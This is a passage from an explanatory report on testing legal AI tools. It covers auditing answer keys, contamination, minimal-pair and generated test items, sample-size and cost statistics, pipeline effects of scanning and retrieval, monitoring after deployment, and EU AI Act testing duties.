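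The correction is well documented, but it probably makes STARA's score slightly too high. Some of the researchers had helped build the tool, and they rechecked only the answers that differed from the survey. Such a recheck can raise the score but never lower it, because if STARA and the attorneys both missed the same provision, the answer would still count as right. An audit should therefore include a random sample of answers marked correct.

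Some disagreements came from the questions. Michigan's code still contains a formula for benefit years that began before October 2000, and the test didn't specify whether an expired rule counted. Each item based on real law needs a date, and someone has to recheck it when the law changes. *NitiBench+* reports that 2.3% of the citations in the main part of an earlier Thai test were out of date after two years.

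The lawyers who audit the reference answers also need testing. A tester can reverse a few answers and see who notices. When Mahadi and colleagues planted 16 obvious errors in translated exam questions, the weaker of two AI reviewers caught three. The scorer needs testing too, on replies whose grades are already known. In the same study, extra training raised one small model's score by 50 percentage points when the scorer accepted only one exact answer format. Reading the model's preferred option directly reduced the gain to 3 points, because most of what the model had learned was how to format its answer.

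If an audit finds that only the key or the scorer was wrong, the tester can regrade the saved replies. If the clause, facts or question needs correcting, the models must answer again. If no answer is defensible, the tester moves the item to the disputed set and should publish the totals before and after the move.

### Keeping remembered answers out

*Contamination* means that a model's training data contained the test material or its answers. A model could get a famous case right because it has read about the result, even if it ignores the clause. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) checked for contamination in a test of 5,314 questions based on court opinions. A model replaced the case names and citations with invented ones and left the legal reasoning unchanged. GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

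Arvin calls this encouraging but not conclusive, which seems right. The typical rewrite changed about 10% of the text, so a model could still have recognized the rest. The rewriting also changed the courts as well as the names, which can affect the outcome. In Diplock's case, moving the dispute from England to Scotland could have saved the gift. Anonymizing a legal item should change the people and places but keep the governing law, or state that law in full.

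An invented statute is a stronger control because no court has applied it and no website discusses it. It works best alongside a famous case with a decisive edit. A tester could add the comma to the real Maine statute and see whether the model still says that the drivers win. Comparing this famous pair with an invented pair, such as the one about flowers, helps explain a wrong answer:

| Famous pair | Invented pair | Likely explanation |
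|---|---|---|
| Right on the original only | Right on both | The model recalls the famous result |
| Right on the original only | Right on one version only | The model misses this kind of edit |
| Right on both | Right on one version only | Commentary on the case supplied both answers |
| Right on both | Right on both | The model responds to the wording |

The third pattern is a real possibility for the Maine case, because the court's opinion explains what the comma would have done. Establishing any of these patterns takes a group of similar items, not just one.

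Minimal pairs also limit how much a model can gain from general legal knowledge. Mahadi and colleagues gave models five sections of an act, including the one that governed the question, and then replaced that section with an irrelevant one. Qwen3.5-4B answered 94% of the questions correctly with the governing section and 79% without it, so most of its correct answers evidently didn't depend on that section. In Brandt's case, removing the exemption would leave both versions with the same facts and question, so a model that always answers identical prompts the same way couldn't get both right.

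Keeping some cases secret helps keep a test useful. *NitiBench+* publishes 498 cases and withholds another 500 for ranking models. The published files contain a *canary string*, a distinctive sequence of characters that developers can search for to remove the files from training data. This works only if developers cooperate, so a test with published answers should eventually be replaced with new items.

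### Generating items by program

Programs can write new test questions faster than lawyers can. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) generates questions about which possessions a bankrupt person can keep. Legal experts labeled more than 500 possessions with the rules that could protect them and translated those rules into a form a computer can apply. The program then combines people, places and possessions into a story and calculates the answer. A language model suggested phrasings for the stories, and a legal professional screened them before use. The published test has 9,765 questions.

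The generator can change one factor at a time. In one experiment, the researchers added irrelevant facts and unsupported opinions to the stories. These additions did little harm to the scores of GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the simpler tasks, but lowered them substantially when the models had to work out the best way to protect all the possessions.

These experiments vary the story and the number of rules, but they don't compare two wordings of one rule. To extend the method to do that, a tester could change "or" to "and" in both the plumber's policy and the formula behind it. The program could then calculate the answer under each formula for every combination of facts, and keep the combinations where the two answers differ. This avoids the problem, raised by Gardner and colleagues, that a program usually can't determine whether an automatic edit changes the right answer unless it can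 already do the task.

A lawyer or a separately written program still has to check a sample of calculated answers. Xiao and Cai found that some reference answers in *OpenExempt* contradicted each other. In one, a rule could protect at most $4,450 of the value of an $8,200 car, but in a later one the same rule protected the whole car. Similar conflicts affected 33 of the 100 records in that part of the test. Running the program again reproduced the conflicts because the same code had produced the answers.

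A generator also makes near-copies easily. Fifty versions of Brandt's case with different names and flowers would reveal less than fifty separately written clauses, so how large a test should be depends partly on how much its items differ.

The larger limitation is that formulas leave out wording that requires judgment. Servantez and colleagues excluded rules that depend on phrases such as "reasonably necessary" because they wanted objectively correct answers. Generated items therefore work well for testing "and", "or", amounts and nested exceptions. Lawyers still have to write the items about commas whose effect depends on context and words that reasonable people read differently.

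## How much testing is enough before and after deployment?

Suppose a law firm tests a contract-review product on 59 decisive edits, and the product catches all of them. That doesn't show the product never misses one, because a product that misses 2% of such edits would still catch all 59 about 30% of the time. Whether 59 edits are enough depends on how serious a miss would be, how often decisive edits turn up in the firm's work, and whether the firm tested the whole product or only the model inside it.

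### What a clean result proves

If a product misses each edit with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, the chance that it catches all *n* edits is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a miss rate of 5% and 59 edits, that is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. If a firm approves only products that catch all 59, a product with a 5% miss rate has less than a 1 in 20 chance of approval. Statisticians describe a perfect score on this test as giving 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. To support a rate below 1% with the same confidence, the product has to catch all of 299 edits.

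Insisting on a clean result also rejects many good products. A firm can avoid this by using more items and allowing a few misses:

| Items | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if it misses 5% | Chance of passing if it misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 93% |

The firm has to choose a row before the test. If it starts with 59 items, sees a miss and keeps adding items until the product passes, a bad product gets several chances to pass and the figures no longer apply.

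The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't work here. It multiplies the share of misses by the share of catches, so a product with no misses on 59 items gets a margin of zero, even though 59 items can't show that it never misses. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

### Ten copies of one clause are not ten items

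These calculations assume that results on different items are independent. Items made from one template break that assumption, because a model that misreads the comma in Nadia Brandt's flower law will probably misread it again in a version about vegetables. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same point about reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. If results within a group always match, the group counts as a single observation.

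Survey researchers have a formula for the cases in between, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, applies to model testing:

effective number of items = number of items / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of items per template, and ρ measures how alike the results within a template are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For 300 items made from 30 templates, *n* is 10:

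| ρ | Effective number of items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 107 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 30 |

With ρ at 0.5, a clean result on 300 items is weaker evidence than one on 59 independent items. This is approximate because the formula was made for averages. Testers also can't estimate ρ when a product has no misses, so the cautious choice is to count templates instead of items. Asking the same question ten times doesn't produce ten independent items either.

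Each kind of edit also needs enough test items of its own, because a clean overall result is weak evidence about any one kind. If a test has seven items for each of nine kinds, catching all 63 suggests an overall miss rate below 5%. But a product that misses a third of all decisive commas would still catch all seven comma items about 6% of the time.

Testing each of the nine kinds with 59 items takes 531 items. A product that misses only 1% of edits would have about a 0.5% chance of catching all of them, so a firm that demanded a perfect score on every kind would almost always reject it. With 153 items per kind and three misses allowed on each, the same product would pass all nine parts about 53% of the time. That takes 1,377 items, which is a lot of work for lawyers and a good reason to let programs generate the kinds that don't require judgment.

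### Fifty false alarms for four or five finds

Most tests contain far more decisive edits than real contracts do. Suppose the other side returns a set of contracts with 1,000 clauses and has made decisive edits to five. The product catches 90% of decisive edits and wrongly flags 5% of the other clauses. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 clauses with decisive edits | 4.5 | 0.5 |
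| 995 other clauses | 50 | 945 |

Only about one in 12 of the product's flags is correct. In a test where half the clauses had decisive edits, about 95% of its flags would be correct, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure. The product catches each decisive edit 90% of the time, so it has only a 59% chance (0.9^5) of catching all five.

Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would reduce the number of false alarms to about five, roughly one for each true find. But showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5% takes 598 independent harmless items with no false alarms, so a test may need more harmless items than decisive ones.

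### Letting the costs set the pass mark

A miss can cost far more than a false alarm, which wastes a few minutes of a lawyer's time. If reading a clause costs $30, the 50 false alarms cost about $1,500, while reading all 1,000 clauses would cost $30,000. The firm saves most of that money by not reading the clauses that the product leaves unflagged. This is worthwhile only if the remaining risk in those clauses is small enough:

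(decisive edits missed / clauses not flagged) × cost of a miss < cost of reading a clause

With half an edit missed on average among about 946 unflagged clauses, the two sides are equal when a miss costs about $57,000. If misses cost more than that, a lawyer should read every clause despite the product. The same calculation gives a pass mark for more expensive mistakes, and the pass mark determines how many items the firm needs:

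| Average cost of a missed edit | Highest acceptable miss rate | Items needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| $57,000 | 10% | 29 |
| $200,000 | 2.8% | 106 |
| $1 million | 0.57% | 525 |

These figures assume that a lawyer who reads a clause always spots the edit, which overstates lawyers' accuracy. They also assume five decisive edits per 1,000 clauses. If such edits were rarer, the firm could accept a higher miss rate.

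Costs can also determine how readily a product should flag a clause. Suppose a more sensitive setting catches 98% of decisive edits but wrongly flags 20% of the other clauses. It finds 0.4 more edits on average and adds 149 false alarms, which cost about $4,500. Each extra edit found therefore costs about $11,200, which is worth paying for a clause that limits liability but not for one about the font size of notices.

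The person who sets the pass mark may not be the one harmed by mistakes. If an insurer's claims tool misreads "or" as "and", the insurer saves money each time the tool wrongly rejects a plumber's claim. A pass mark based only on the insurer's costs would be too lenient, so it should also include the plumber's losses.

### Testing the whole product

Tests give the model the correct text, but in a real product other software handles the text first and may damage it. The model can then read the damaged clause correctly and still give the wrong answer. If a scanner loses the comma in "wrapping for sale, or delivery", the model should conclude that Brandt gets overtime, which is right for the text it received but wrong under the law.

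*The Hidden Structure* (Braun, Lilienbeck and Mentjukov, 2025) measured how much the preparation of a contract's text affects a model's answers. The researchers, from the law firm Osborne Clarke, asked two OpenAI models 928 questions about terms such as exclusivity and non-compete clauses. The models had to identify whether the contract contained the term and, if so, quote the clause exactly.

| Text given to the model | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
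|---|---|---|
| Original, with its layout | 68% | 49% |
| Original, with line breaks stripped | 48% | 47% |
| Page images read by ordinary scanning software | 49% | 47% |
| Page images read by GPT-4o | 67% | 47% |

GPT-4.1's score fell by about 20 percentage points when the layout was lost, and a better program for reading the page images recovered almost all of that. Moving the instructions to the system prompt and telling the model to expect structured text raised its score to 78% on the originals but only to 57% on the ordinary scans.

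Some of the loss may come from the scoring. A model that finds the right clause but copies a scanning error with it fails the exact match, although a lawyer would be satisfied. A correct "no" needs no quotation, so scores near 48% could mean that the models were getting credit mainly for "no" answers. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of lost commas. A firm can test this itself by printing and scanning its test clauses, then comparing the result with the original files.

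*Retrieval* causes a different problem when it leaves out text the model needs. Many products search a collection of documents for the passages that best match a question and give the model only those. In the plumber's policy, clause 3 covers tools stolen from a vehicle and clause 9 excludes some overnight thefts. If the search returns clause 3 but not clause 9, the model answers without the exclusion. A search can also return a rule without its proviso when the two are in separate paragraphs.

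Search software often compares embeddings, the same kind of measure that barely changed after one-word edits in *LexFlip*. If the insurer's files contain last year's "or" policy and this year's "and" policy, such a search will probably rank them almost equally. A test should include both versions, and the tester should record which passages reached the model in order to tell whether the search or the model caused a mistake. Giving the model the whole document avoids the search but may not solve the problem. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites earlier research in which models did worse when the relevant information was in the middle of a long text.

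Summaries can drop the words that decide a case. "Tools are covered if the van was secure" is a fair summary of both the "and" policy and the "or" policy, so nobody could decide the plumber's claim from it. Asking another model to look for omissions is a weak safeguard because the models in *AbsenceBench* were much worse at finding deleted lines than added ones. A better test is to summarize both versions of a minimal pair and ask a person to decide the claim from the summaries alone.

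### Typing errors and people without lawyers

The plumber will not describe her loss as a lawyer would. Lou and Shin argue that legal tests measure an upper bound on performance, because a legal expert has already selected and ordered the relevant facts. About three-quarters of civil cases in US state courts involve at least one person without a lawyer. Court staff and judges report that these people often leave out important facts or bury them in a long story.

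Lou and Shin tested three small OpenAI models on altered versions of 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. In some versions, they inserted a typing error every two, three or four words. In others, they put sentences about beautiful scenery around the question or in the middle of it. The models were generally less accurate on the altered questions, though more typing errors didn't always lead to a lower score, and the ranking of the models changed.

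This evidence is modest because the models were small and old, and few people make a mistake in every fourth word. Some of the errors also changed the meaning. In the published example, swapping letters turned "on demand of Katrina" into "no demand fo Katrina", and a question about which statements "do not apply" lost the "o" in "not". A wrong answer to a question missing its negation doesn't necessarily mean the model failed.

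For a claims tool, a tester could write each set of facts twice, once as a lawyer would and once as a plumber might type it on a phone, and check that the answers match. A third version should leave out whether the van was locked. Under the "and" policy, a van parked in a garage is covered only if it was also locked, so the tool should ask whether it was.

### Checks after deployment

A product's behavior can change after it passes a test. Claude Opus 4.6's errors on the spacecraft rules mostly disappeared within six weeks under the same model name, and an unannounced change could just as easily make a product worse. The firm should therefore rerun a fixed test after every known update to the model, the prompt, the scanner or the search software, and also on a regular schedule to catch unannounced changes.

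Suppose an update makes the product miss 12 edits it used to catch and catch 4 it used to miss. If the update had made no difference overall, each of these 16 changes would have been equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the chance of 12 or more losses would be about 4%. That is a good reason to hold the update back. The evidence would be weaker if most of the 12 came from one template. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes how to adjust for this when two models answer the same grouped questions.

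If an earlier draft or standard form exists, the firm should also run an ordinary file comparison to find the changes and use the model to judge which ones matter. Comparing a scanned contract with the electronic draft also exposes missing commas, but someone should check the page to see whether the scanner lost them or the other side removed them.

Firms are unlikely to find misses by having a lawyer read a random sample of the clauses that the product didn't flag, because the edits are so rare. In the example above, the 946 unflagged clauses contain half a missed edit on average, so a sample of 100 would contain a missed edit only about one time in 19.

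Planted edits are more efficient. Someone inserts a known decisive edit into a copy of a contract, sends it through the normal process and records whether anyone catches it. Because the edit passes through the scanner, the model and the reviewer, the result measures all three together. Ten planted edits can't show that the miss rate is below 1%, but they are likely to expose a large, sudden increase. If the rate had jumped to 30%, the chance of catching all ten would be about 3%. The firm needs a log of every planted edit and a rule that altered copies never leave the firm, because a forgotten edit could end up in a real contract.

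Planted edits also test the human reviewer, whom firms often treat as the final safeguard. If the product flags 90% of decisive edits and the reviewer recognizes 90% of those as real, together they catch only 81%. A reviewer who has dismissed 11 false alarms may well dismiss the twelfth flag too, even if it is real. Lawyers make mistakes even without false alarms, as the junior lawyers' results in Onit's comparison showed.

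### What professional guidance and the EU AI Act require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, ties the amount of checking to the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarize many long contracts may not have to read them all after checking the summaries against a smaller set of the contracts and finding them accurate. That is sensible for common terms but risky for rare ones. If one contract in 20 has an unusual term, a random sample of ten will include no such contract about 60% of the time.

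The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires testing, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the text as of 27 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must test these systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. They must also keep reviewing the risks for as long as the system is in use, taking account of data gathered after release. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists guidance on post-release monitoring plans among the documents the Commission must publish.

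Most tools discussed here probably fall outside this duty. The relevant category, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. That includes a program that drafts judgments or suggests to a judge how a precedent applies to the facts, but not a law firm's own contract-review tool.

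Some of the exclusions concern details that have decided cases. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* says that court transcription software is not high-risk, even if it inserts punctuation and its errors could affect someone's rights. A program that improves the style of a judge's draft "without changing the content" is also exempt. Such a program would need testing to see whether moving a comma changes the content. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were out for consultation in May 2026, so the exclusions may still change.

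The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also softened a duty that does apply to ordinary law firms in the EU. They no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI well enough, but they must take measures to support that understanding.

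Updating the underlying model may also have legal consequences. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan for it in its initial assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems. A provider that expects to replace its model every few months therefore has a reason to plan the retesting from the start.

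The testing article doesn't specify a maximum miss rate. Technical standards could eventually provide more detail, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on providers' quality management, and that the others were still in development.
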